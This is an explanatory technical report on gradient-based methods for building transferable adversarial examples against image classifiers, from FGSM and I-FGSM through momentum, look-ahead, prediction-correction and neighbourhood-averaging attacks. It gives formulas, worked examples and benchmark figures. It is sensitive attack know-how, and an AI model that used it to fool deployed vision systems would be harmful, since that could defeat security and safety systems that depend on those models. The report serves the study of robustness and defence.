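# Optimization methods for transferable adversarial examples and how they change the perturbation update

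## How does a plain gradient attack build an adversarial example, and why does it transfer badly?

An adversarial example is an input, most often a photograph, altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives it the wrong label. People usually don't notice the change. The same altered photograph often fools other models too, including models with a different architecture, a property called transferability. This matters for security because an attacker who cannot look inside a system may still fool it with an example built on their own model. Optimization methods for transferable adversarial examples compute the alteration so that it still works on other models. Most of them start from the same simple procedure, which follows the gradient of a classifier's loss to increase that loss, and change part of the formula for each step.

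An image classifier takes an image x and returns a probability for each possible label. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x when the true label is y. It is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives to the true label. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which has one number per pixel giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. Computing the whole gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. This is called a gradient evaluation, and it is the usual unit for measuring an attack's computation.

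Without a limit on the change, the task would be trivial, because an attacker could simply replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel may change from its original value. Here "pixel" means a single colour value, so a colour image of 299 by 299 points has 268,203 of them. A common budget is 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or 16/255 when pixels are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared attacks at budgets from 2 to 128, then limited all further experiments to 16 or less because people see such changes as faint noise, if they see them at all. The permitted images form a box around the original, called the ε-box.

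Two models take part. The attacker holds the surrogate model and can compute its gradients. The victim model is the one that the finished example should fool, and the attacker never touches it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, set this situation apart from two other kinds of black-box attack, in which the attacker learns from the victim's scores or from its labels. A transfer attacker gets neither. What remains is a problem about the surrogate alone:

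maximize J_surrogate(x′, y) over all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

The attacker maximizes a quantity that does not involve the victim, but the attack is measured by its success rate, the percentage of finished examples that the victim misclassifies. In the untargeted attacks treated here, any wrong label counts as a success.

### One step, many steps, and a random start

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

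x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign step moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This is the best choice if the loss is a linear function of the image within the budget. In that case, changing pixel i by δᵢ adds gᵢδᵢ to the loss, where gᵢ is that pixel's gradient, so the loss rises most when every pixel moves to its limit. The total gain is ε·m·n for n pixels with an average gradient size of m. This gain grows with the number of pixels while the budget stays fixed, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect. For logistic regression, a linear model, the method gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after the sign step with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

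For a two-pixel image x = (100, 150) with ε = 16 and a loss gradient of (+0.02, −0.005) at x, FGSM produces (116, 134). If the loss were linear, it would rise by 16 × 0.02 + 16 × 0.005 = 0.40. The second pixel moves as far as the first even though it has only a quarter of the influence on the loss. Later work disputes this feature of the sign step. In this linear example, leaving the second pixel unchanged would reduce the increase by 0.08 without letting the first pixel move further, because ε limits each pixel separately.

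Deep networks are not linear across the whole box, though, so the gradient at the starting point becomes a less accurate guide as the image moves. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for a single sign step to work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports direct evidence against this. An image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network, and the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does. The sign step still fools many models, but an attacker who wants reliable success against the surrogate has a reason to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

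Kurakin and colleagues did so in the physical-world paper with what they called the basic iterative method, now better known as I-FGSM:

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))).

Clip moves any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. They changed each pixel by α = 1 per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 20 steps at a budget of ε = 16. A common later convention fixes the number of steps T and sets α = ε/T, so that T steps cannot change a pixel by more than ε. This method is the same as FGSM when T = 1, and it needs ten gradient evaluations instead of one when T = 10.

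On the two-pixel image with T = 10, each step moves a pixel by 1.6. The first step leads to (101.6, 148.4), for an estimated gain of 0.04. Suppose the loss surface curves, so that the attacker's new gradient at this point is (+0.018, +0.002). The second step then leads to (103.2, 150.0), so the first pixel rises again and the second returns to its starting value. FGSM would have moved the second pixel to 134 using only the first gradient, even though the sign of that pixel's gradient had changed after a tenth of the distance. After ten steps, the first pixel will be at 116 if its gradient never changes sign. The second, with eight steps left from 150, will end between 137.2 and 162.8.

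The remaining standard attack is projected gradient descent, PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran from random starting points:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))), with x₀ drawn at random from the ε-box.

Π stands for projection, which moves an image that has left the box to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this means clipping each pixel separately, so the step is the same as in I-FGSM and the difference is the random start. Suppose the random start is (109, 136), the step size is 4, and the gradient has signs (+, −). The step gives (113, 132), but the second pixel can't go below 134, so projection returns (113, 134).

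Tramèr and colleagues argued in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that the loss surface right next to an unaltered image can be jagged, which makes a gradient taken exactly there misleading. They therefore added a small random step before the gradient step, and this strengthened the single-step attack on all the models they tried.

Mądry and colleagues mapped the peaks of the loss inside the box on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) by restarting the climb from 100,000 random points around a single image. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but with almost the same loss. They concluded that a model that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. For a transfer attack, if many peaks have nearly the same loss on the surrogate, that loss can't be used to predict which of them will also fool another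 model. Whether the attack transfers then depends on which peak the path of the updates leads to.

### Two meanings of "optimization-based"

All of these attacks solve an optimization problem, at least roughly, so it is odd that older papers reserve the label "optimization-based" for something else. There it means attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in neural networks, searched for them with L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimizer. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), is the best-known successor. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives its objective as

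minimize ‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′, t), with every pixel of x′ between 0 and 1,

where t is the label the attacker wants. The term f is the margin by which the best-scoring other label still beats t, and it drops to zero once t wins. From then on the optimizer works only on shrinking the change. A search over the constant c finds the balance that gives the smallest successful change. According to the review, L-BFGS attacks the same problem with the cross-entropy loss in place of the margin.

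In this formulation, the size of the change results from the optimization, whereas FGSM and its descendants fix it in advance. When Carlini and Wagner tried to minimize the largest change to any pixel, plain gradient descent got stuck oscillating, because the penalty applied only to the largest change and ignored another just below it. They replaced it with a penalty on every change above a threshold. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) uses the label in the older sense and leaves such attacks out of its comparisons because they aren't guaranteed to produce a result within the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the older sense, distinguishing FGSM from Carlini and Wagner's attack by whether the size of the change is fixed in advance.

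Surveys of transferability use different names for these attacks. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls a method optimization-based if it optimizes the perturbation directly on one or more surrogates, rather than training a generator network to produce perturbations. Within that class, it uses "optimization technique" for a narrower group of methods that keep the ε-box and the surrogate but redesign the update. Wang and colleagues classify much the same group as "gradient-based". This report covers the narrower group, with I-FGSM as the baseline.

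### Perfect on the surrogate, worse on everyone else

Taking more steps makes the attack stronger against the surrogate. Dong and colleagues measured how well it works against other models. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all their models classified correctly, so that errors on the original images could not inflate the success rates, and set the budget at 16 and the number of steps at 10. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for examples made on Google's Inception-v3 image classifier.

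| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate every time but fools Inception-v4 less than a quarter of the time. FGSM uses a tenth of the computation and fails on more than a quarter of the images on its own surrogate, but it fools all three victim models more often than I-FGSM does. These figures come from a 2018 conference paper that tested even older networks, so they don't show how strong a modern attack is. The ordering has held up better than the numbers, since Wang and colleagues, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, also found FGSM ahead of I-FGSM on every victim they tested.

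FGSM usually transfers better than I-FGSM, but not always. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with four surrogates, each against six other models, and FGSM transferred better in 22 of the 24 pairings. In both exceptions, the victim was Inception-v3. Examples from Inception-v4 fooled it 35.8% of the time with I-FGSM and 32.7% with FGSM, and examples from Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled it 37.8% and 32.6% of the time, respectively.

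The size of the gap also depends on how transfer is measured. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio reported the effect before Dong and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained two copies of Inception-v3 from different random starting weights and tested examples made on the first copy against the second. Of the examples that fooled the first copy, 56% of those made with FGSM and 46% of those made with the iterative attack also fooled the second. This measure excludes examples that failed on the first copy, and FGSM produces many more of those. When they counted all the examples, the error rates on the second copy were nearly equal, at 52% and 51%. Those rates seem to include images that the second copy would have misclassified anyway, and a standard Inception-v3 misclassifies about a fifth of clean images. On a stricter criterion, where an attack succeeds only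 if the true label drops out of the model's top five guesses, FGSM still led by 28% to 17% when all the examples were counted.

Gu and colleagues still use the filtered measure, defining the "fooling rate" as the share of surrogate-fooling examples that also fool the victim. On that definition, FGSM's 28.2% on Inception-v4 could be as high as 39% (28.2 divided by 72.3, if every example that transferred had also fooled the surrogate), while I-FGSM's 22.8% would not change. Dong and colleagues did not filter, so filtering cannot have produced the gap in the table, though it can easily make such a gap look larger than it is.

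The usual explanation for poor transfer is overfitting. Dong and colleagues compare making an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data and an unseen victim as the test data. On this account, FGSM underfits because it relies on one gradient and misses even some of its own surrogate's weaknesses. I-FGSM overfits because it follows the surrogate's loss surface closely, including features that exist only because of that network's particular weights, and ends on a peak that other networks do not share. The result with the two copies of Inception-v3 fits this explanation well. Although the copies had the same architecture and training images, more than half of the iterative examples that fooled one failed on the other.

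The overfitting explanation is still a hypothesis. Kurakin and colleagues offered it as "one possible explanation" and said they had not looked into it further. Dong and colleagues took it as proven because success on the victim models gradually fell as they raised the number of I-FGSM steps from one to ten. Overfitting would produce that decline, but so would anything else that changes with the number of steps, and the curve only measures the original gap at ten points instead of two. Their account also refers to "poor local maxima", but if the peaks that Mądry and colleagues found on smaller images are any guide, these maxima do not have a low surrogate loss. They would have to be poor only for other models, which the surrogate's loss does not show.

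The number of steps also affects the size of the perturbation. FGSM moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the full 16. Under I-FGSM with steps of ε/T, any pixel whose gradient flips sign ends short of its limit, like the second pixel in the worked example, so the overall perturbation is smaller at the same budget. Larger perturbations transfer better. Kurakin and colleagues found that doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raised the number of examples that transferred by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1%. Dong and colleagues mention the overall size of the perturbation as a second possible reason why momentum helps. Part of FGSM's lead could therefore come from its larger perturbation rather than from less overfitting, and a comparison at equal ε cannot separate the two.

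## What do momentum and look-ahead steps change in the update?

I-FGSM uses only the current gradient for each step, so the change to a pixel reverses direction whenever its gradient changes sign. Dong and colleagues replaced the current gradient with a running sum of all the gradients so far. Their attack, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), roughly doubles I-FGSM's success against unseen models without needing more gradient evaluations. Many later attacks change where the gradients come from, often by computing them at a point the image has not yet reached.

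### MI-FGSM line by line

The attack starts at the original image, x₀ = x, with an empty sum, g₀ = 0. It then repeats two lines T times:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁), with α = ε/T.

The accumulator g has one entry per pixel. The first line multiplies the old accumulator by the decay factor μ and adds the new gradient, which is first divided by its L1 norm so that the absolute values of its entries sum to 1. The second line is the sign step of I-FGSM with the accumulator in place of the gradient.

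Dividing the gradient by its norm would have no effect in I-FGSM, because scaling a gradient doesn't change its sign. It matters when gradients are summed, because one large gradient can outweigh several small ones, and Dong and colleagues noticed that gradient size varies from step to step. The cross-entropy loss accounts for some of this variation. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p(y | x), which is 0.1 when the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 once the attack has reduced that probability to 0.01. Other things being equal, a late gradient would count about ten times as much as an early one. Dividing by the norm gives them equal weight. Dong and colleagues add that any other norm would also work.

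A gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the accumulated sum, where μ is the decay factor. At μ = 0, only the current gradient is left, and the attack is I-FGSM. At μ = 0.5, a gradient from three steps ago has one eighth the weight of the current one. At μ = 1, the usual setting, there is no decay, and all normalized gradients have equal weight.

Here is a two-pixel example with μ = 1, in which both attacks receive the same three gradients. (In a real run they would receive different ones as soon as their images differed.)

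| Step | Normalized gradient | I-FGSM moves | Accumulator | MI-FGSM moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up | (0.6, 0.4) | up, up |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) | up, down | (1.3, 0.1) | up, up |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.2) | up, up | (2.1, 0.3) | up, up |

With a step size of 1.6, I-FGSM moves the second pixel up, down and up again, so it ends 1.6 above its original value. MI-FGSM moves it up three times, so it ends 4.8 above.

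The result depends on both μ and the normalization in the first line. At the second step, the accumulator stays positive for the second pixel only if 0.4μ is greater than 0.3, so μ must exceed 0.75. At μ = 0.5, MI-FGSM would make the same moves as I-FGSM. If the raw gradients were (0.6, 0.4), (7, −3) and (8, 2), and the attack added them up without normalizing, the second pixel's running totals would be 0.4, −2.6 and −0.6, so the pixel would go up once and then down twice.

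Momentum changes which pixels reach the edge of the budget. Under I-FGSM, only pixels whose gradient has the same sign at every step reach it, and a single reversal in ten steps leaves a pixel at 12.8 out of 16. Under MI-FGSM, only the running total has to keep its sign, so a pixel with a weak but steady tendency in one direction can reach its limit despite occasional reversals. More pixels end at the edge, and the perturbation gets larger. In the example, its Euclidean length is 5.1 for I-FGSM and 6.8 for MI-FGSM.

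The accumulator also reacts late when a gradient changes sign permanently. Suppose a pixel's normalized gradient is +0.2 for five steps and −0.2 for the next five. I-FGSM returns the pixel to its original value. MI-FGSM increases it for nine steps, until the accumulated gradient reaches zero at the tenth, and leaves it 14.4 above its original value. MI-FGSM is not even guaranteed to converge. These are defects when the goal is to maximize the surrogate's loss, but they may not matter to an attacker who wants to fool other models.

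### What the 2018 experiments measured

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM with μ = 1 under the same conditions as FGSM and I-FGSM. For examples made on Inception-v3, the success rate rose from 22.8% with I-FGSM to 48.8% with MI-FGSM against Inception-v4, from 19.9% to 48.0% against Inception-ResNet-v2, and from 16.2% to 35.6% against ResNet-v2-152. MI-FGSM still fooled the surrogate every time. Across four surrogates, each tested against six victims, MI-FGSM beat FGSM and I-FGSM in all 24 pairings and more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate in 20 of them.

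In half of those pairings, the victim had been trained on adversarial examples from several other models as a defence. Doubling the success rate against these adversarially trained victims still left it low, as MI-FGSM reached at most 26.1% on any of them from a single surrogate.

To find out why momentum helped, the team varied one setting at a time. They first tried decay factors (μ) from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The attack's success rate against each victim model rose until μ was about 1, then fell at higher values, where old gradients outweigh new ones.

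As the number of steps increased from one to ten, MI-FGSM's success against other models stayed high, while I-FGSM's gradually declined. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and made the steps smaller than ε/10, taking correspondingly more of them. MI-FGSM's average success on five victim models then gradually fell. Momentum seems to postpone the decline that I-FGSM shows from the start.

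In another test, Dong and colleagues fixed the step size at 1 and raised the perturbation budget from 1 to 40. Success against ResNet-v2-152 grew about linearly with the budget for all three attacks. It grew fastest for MI-FGSM, so that attack could reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation.

The last test compared the directions of successive updates using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over the 1,000 images, the similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM. From this, the researchers argued that momentum carries the image past "holes", small regions where the surrogate makes errors that other models don't share, and that I-FGSM gets trapped in them.

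This measurement is weak evidence for that claim, because two successive accumulators share all but one of their terms and will be similar whatever the gradients are. Suppose the gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to one another, so that they are as unrelated as possible. With μ = 1, the cosine between the sum of the first s gradients and the sum of the first t is √(s/t), which is 0.71 between the first sum and the second, and 0.95 between the ninth and the tenth. Taking signs lowers these values but doesn't remove the effect. The test confirms that momentum smooths the path, which it does by construction, but doesn't show whether the smoother path avoids regions peculiar to the surrogate.

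Dong and colleagues also offered the larger perturbation as an explanation, and one of their additional experiments doesn't rule it out. That experiment limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation but not the change to individual pixels. When they attacked six surrogates together, momentum raised success on a seventh model, Inception-v3, from 65.3% to 89.7%. Each step in this version has length ε/T, so the perturbation reaches the full length ε only if all the steps point the same way. Steps that change direction end closer to the original image. Momentum aligns the steps, so it probably produces a larger perturbation here too.

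### Computing the gradient ahead of the image

When MI-FGSM computes a new gradient, the accumulator already determines much of the next step. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a variant of gradient descent that takes advantage of this. It first moves to the point where momentum alone would lead, computes the gradient there, and uses it to correct the momentum before taking the real step. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into an attack called NI-FGSM:

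zₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(zₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(zₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

NI-FGSM uses zₜ only to compute the gradient. The step still starts from xₜ, and each step still takes one gradient evaluation. In the two-pixel example, let the original image be (100, 150). After the first step, the image is (101.6, 151.6) and the accumulator is (0.6, 0.4), so NI-FGSM computes the next gradient at (102.56, 152.24). If the second pixel's gradient changes sign between those two points, the accumulator includes the change one step earlier than it would under MI-FGSM.

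On real images, the printed NI-FGSM formula barely moves the look-ahead point. L1 normalization spreads a total of 1 over the 268,203 entries of a 299-by-299 colour image. At the tenth step the accumulator holds nine gradients, so its average entry is at most 9/268,203, and the look-ahead point lies about 0.003% of a normal step from the current image. NI-FGSM should therefore behave almost exactly like MI-FGSM. The look-ahead step is long enough to be useful only if each gradient is divided by the average size of its entries instead, which makes the step 268,203 times longer. In MI-FGSM, both normalizations give identical results because a constant factor doesn't change signs. Experiments found clear differences between the two attacks, which suggests that the code used much longer look-ahead steps than the printed formula gives.

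On Inception-v4, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Lin and colleagues reported success rates of 52.6% for NI-FGSM and 20.7% for I-FGSM. Most of that gap comes from momentum, which both NI-FGSM and MI-FGSM use. In a direct comparison over 4 to 16 steps, NI-FGSM outperformed MI-FGSM at the same number of steps, or matched it with fewer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports results for all these attacks at ten steps. The last column of the table averages its results on three adversarially trained victim models.

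| Attack, with Inception-v3 as surrogate | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2-101 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 20.3 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 4.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 44.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 | 11.2 |
| NI-FGSM | 51.9 | 50.4 | 41.0 | 10.8 |
| Look-ahead along the previous gradient | 60.2 | 59.1 | 49.0 | 12.0 |

Looking ahead raises the attack success rate by 5 to 8 percentage points against normally trained models, but not against adversarially trained ones. MI-FGSM's 44.5% success rate on Inception-v4 is 4 points lower than Dong and colleagues measured on a different random set of 1,000 images, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

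The last row comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues changed the direction of the look-ahead jump. They used the gradient from the previous step alone instead of the accumulated gradient, and kept the rest of the update the same. This added another 8 to 9 points on ordinary victims with no extra computation. They called the attack PI-FGSM, a name it shares with an unrelated "patch-wise" attack. Their stronger EMI-FGSM averages gradients at several points along the same line. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of direction, because NI-FGSM jumps along a sum of normalized gradients and PI-FGSM jumps along a raw gradient, so the distance changes too.

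Lin and colleagues attributed the gain to Nesterov's correction, which they think helps the attack leave poor local maxima more easily and quickly. This is less convincing because the previous-gradient variant departs from Nesterov's scheme and transfers better. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues claim more broadly that optimizers that converge faster also transfer better, citing three attacks as evidence. But one of these, the Adam-based AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3% in the review's own benchmark, below MI-FGSM's 38.3%. These attacks also have little need for more speed on the surrogate, since I-FGSM already fools it nearly every time within ten steps.

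### Filling the accumulator before the attack starts

MI-FGSM has only one gradient at its first step, so that step is the same as I-FGSM's. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization*, argued that the first few steps therefore go in unreliable directions. Their method, GI-FGSM, first takes P steps of size S · α from the original image, clipping the result to the ε-box each time and accumulating the normalized gradients as usual. It then discards the perturbed image and runs MI-FGSM from the original image with g₀ = g_P.

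The standard setting is P = 5 and S = 10. With α = 1.6, each trial step has size 16, the entire budget. The first trial step lands on the FGSM image, and in each later one a pixel either stays at its limit or jumps back to its original value, so the gradients come from widely separated points in the box. With ten real steps, the attack uses 15 gradient evaluations, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. At μ = 1, the trial gradients make up five of the six terms in the accumulator at the first real step and five of the 15 at the last.

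The trial run raised the success rate of attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, from 44.4% to 54.1% for MI-FGSM and from 52.1% to 58.7% for NI-FGSM. Across four surrogates, it raised MI-FGSM's success on ordinary victims by 9 to 15 points. On adversarially trained victims, the change was between −0.8 and +1.9 points, which could easily be noise with 1,000 images.

GI-FGSM uses more gradients than MI-FGSM, so a fair test requires the same number for both. In the same paper's control, MI-FGSM took five large steps and then ten normal ones, without returning to the original image in between. All attacks in this comparison also randomly transformed the image before computing each gradient, which raises every score.

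| Attack, with Inception-v3 as surrogate | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 85.4 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 57.1 |
| MI-FGSM, 5 large steps, then 10 normal | 85.8 | 84.1 | 87.5 | 39.9 |
| GI-FGSM, 5 trial steps, then 10 normal | 93.4 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 65.7 |

Averaged over all seven models, including the surrogate, the control scored 68.1% and GI-FGSM 81.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that extra steps don't help by themselves and that large ones overfit the surrogate. The results for individual models are evidence against overfitting. Large early steps improved the attack on all three ordinary victims, matching GI-FGSM on ResNet-101, and weakened it only on the adversarially trained victims. An attack that overfits Inception-v3 should also do worse on Inception-v4, but this attack improved there.

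So returning to the original image helps, especially against defended models, but it is unclear how much of the benefit requires large trial steps. In another test, success rose with the search factor S and then levelled off, which suggests that the distance between the trial points matters. A more informative control would be five extra steps of ordinary size, taken from the original image without any trial run.

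Their evidence for unreliable early steps has the same weakness as the similarity test of Dong and colleagues. With MI-FGSM, the cosine between the directions at steps 1 and 3 was nearly 0.3 lower than between steps 8 and 10. With GI-FGSM, the difference was less than 0.1. Sums of completely unrelated gradients would give almost the same differences, because each new gradient changes the sum less as more terms accumulate. For such sums, the √(s/t) formula gives cosines of 0.58 and 0.89 without a trial run, a difference of 0.32. With five trial gradients already in the accumulator, it gives 0.87 and 0.93, a difference of 0.06.

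Wang and colleagues found cosines close to zero between the raw gradients of different steps, before accumulation, and took this as a sign of how random I-FGSM's directions are. This suggests a simpler explanation of why momentum helps. Any component that ten gradients share grows tenfold in their sum, while the unrelated parts partly cancel and grow only about threefold. If the shared component depends more on the image and less on the surrogate's peculiarities, summing gradients would improve transfer whether or not the path escapes any local maximum. No experiment described so far tests whether the shared component has this property.

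The paper's mathematical argument is that, to a first approximation, applying one step's gradient at another step's position raises the loss more when the signs of the two gradients agree more. But this is the loss on the surrogate, where the attack was already succeeding, so the argument doesn't fill the gap either.

### Predicting a step and then correcting it

Wan and Huang (2023), in *Adversarial Attack Based on Prediction-Correction*, approached look-ahead through numerical methods for solving differential equations. Without the sign function and clipping, I-FGSM becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α∇J(xₜ). As α shrinks, the images trace a smooth path of steepest ascent that satisfies dx/dt = ∇J(x). This update is Euler's method, which follows the path by treating the slope at the start of each step as constant until the end of the step.

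The improved Euler method corrects for the change in slope over a step. It takes an ordinary Euler step to predict the next point, computes the slope there, and then repeats the step from the start using the average of the two slopes. For du/dt = u, starting at u = 1 with a step of 0.5, the exact answer is 1.649 and Euler's method gives 1.5. The slope is 1 at the start and 1.5 at the predicted point, so the average is 1.25 and the corrected answer is 1.625. This is much closer to the exact answer, but it takes twice the work.

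Wan and Huang's single-step attack, PC-FGSM, follows the same recipe. With one prediction it computes

x_pre = Clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)))

G = ∇ₓJ(x, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x, y)‖₁ + ∇ₓJ(x_pre, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(x_pre, y)‖₁

x_adv = Clip(x + ε · sign(G)).

The predicted image is the FGSM image. A pixel moves in the opposite direction from its FGSM step if its gradient at the predicted image has the opposite sign and is large enough to outweigh its gradient at the original image. For example, if the normalized gradients are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, −0.6)/1.3 ≈ (0.54, −0.46), their sum G is (1.14, −0.06), so the second pixel goes down although FGSM would have moved it up. The attack can also chain K predictions, each starting from the one before. It then averages their normalized gradients and adds the average to the gradient at the starting image, so the starting gradient has half the weight for any K.

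PC-I-FGSM applies this correction inside every step of I-FGSM. Each step takes K + 1 gradient evaluations, so ten steps with a single prediction take 20. At K = 0 it is plain I-FGSM. Wan and Huang also combined the correction with MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, and reported higher success and better transfer than the same attacks without it. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares the methods under common settings, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Against the VGG-16 classifier, I-FGSM scored 36.5%, PC-I-FGSM 59.1%, and MI-FGSM, with one gradient per step, 57.9%. In this setting, the correction improves on I-FGSM but scores only 1.2 points higher than momentum, which needs at most half as many gradient evaluations.

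The analogy with differential equations is also a poor guide to what should transfer. I-FGSM usually transfers worse than FGSM, even though its smaller steps follow the surrogate's path of steepest ascent more accurately. The sign function weakens the analogy further because it moves every pixel by the same amount, whatever its slope. The gain more plausibly comes from the attack combining gradients from different points, as MI-FGSM does over time.

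According to the same review, IE-FGSM (iterative enhanced Euler's FGSM) averages the gradient at the current image with the gradient at a point further along the current gradient's direction, which takes two gradient evaluations per step. IE-FGSM scored 67.3% on VGG-16, more than 9 points above MI-FGSM. This description would fit PC-I-FGSM with a single prediction almost equally well, yet the two attacks' scores differ by 8 points. Something besides the averaging must account for the difference, such as the number of predictions, the distance to the predicted point or the treatment of past gradients.

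Yang and colleagues proposed direction tuning (DTA) after finding that MI-FGSM's adversarial examples transfer less well when its steps are smaller. They wanted the better direction that small steps give without the back-and-forth movement, which they blamed for the poorer transfer. DTA therefore still updates the image with a large step α. Before each large step, an inner loop starts from the current image and takes K small steps of size α/K, with its own momentum term, and computes a gradient at each of the K sample points. The average of these gradients determines the large step, and the attack discards the samples. Ten large steps require 10 × K gradient evaluations.

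They supported the design with a theorem that the gap between the slope at the current image and the steepest slope within a distance α of it never shrinks as α grows. This is true of any function, because a larger ball contains the smaller one, so its steepest slope can't be lower. The theorem shows that a gradient can be a worse guide over a longer step. It doesn't show whether a better guide to the surrogate's loss leads to better transfer, and the poor results of MI-FGSM with small steps suggest that it need not.

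The paper reports average success rates of 94.5% on five undefended victims and 76.2% against eight defences, compared with 87.9% and 69.1% for the latest gradient-based attacks of the time. The update seems to account for only part of these gains, since the paper's full method also removes unimportant neurons from the surrogate to smooth its decision boundary. In the 2026 benchmark, DTA scored 64.2% on VGG-16, 6 points above MI-FGSM. NI-FGSM, which needs only one gradient per step, reached 66.5% on VGG-16 and was also slightly ahead of DTA on MobileNet-v2. DTA did better than NI-FGSM on the other five undefended victims, by at most 5 points.

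## What is gained by averaging gradients around the current image?

PC-I-FGSM and direction tuning combine several gradients before each step. A larger group of attacks computes 10 or 20 gradients per step at points around the current image and updates the image using their mean. This neighbourhood averaging further raises success on unseen models, by about as much as momentum did. Unlike looking ahead, it also works against adversarially trained models, but it requires 10 to 20 times as many gradient evaluations as MI-FGSM.

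The mean gradient over a neighbourhood is itself the gradient of another function. If r is a random shift from a fixed box, then

average of ∇J(x + r) = ∇(average of J(x + r)),

because the order of averaging and differentiating doesn't matter. The attack therefore climbs a blurred version of the surrogate's loss, in which each point has the average loss of the box around it. Blurring removes features narrower than the box and keeps the broad slope.

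The one-variable loss J(u) = 0.1u + sin u, for example, is a gentle upward slope with ripples. At u = 3 the gradient is 0.1 + cos 3 = −0.89, so a plain gradient step moves left, towards the nearest crest. Averaging over one full ripple, from u − π to u + π, cancels the cosine term and leaves a gradient of 0.1, so the step moves right. If the ripples are specific to the surrogate and other models share the slope, the averaged gradient should transfer better. The averaged gradient is also the gradient of a locally averaged loss. A peak of that loss needs high loss all around it, so these attacks overlap with those that look for flat maxima.

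### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, arrive at the neighbourhood mean in a roundabout way. They define the gradient variance at an image x as

V(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(x + rᵢ, y) − ∇ₓJ(x, y).

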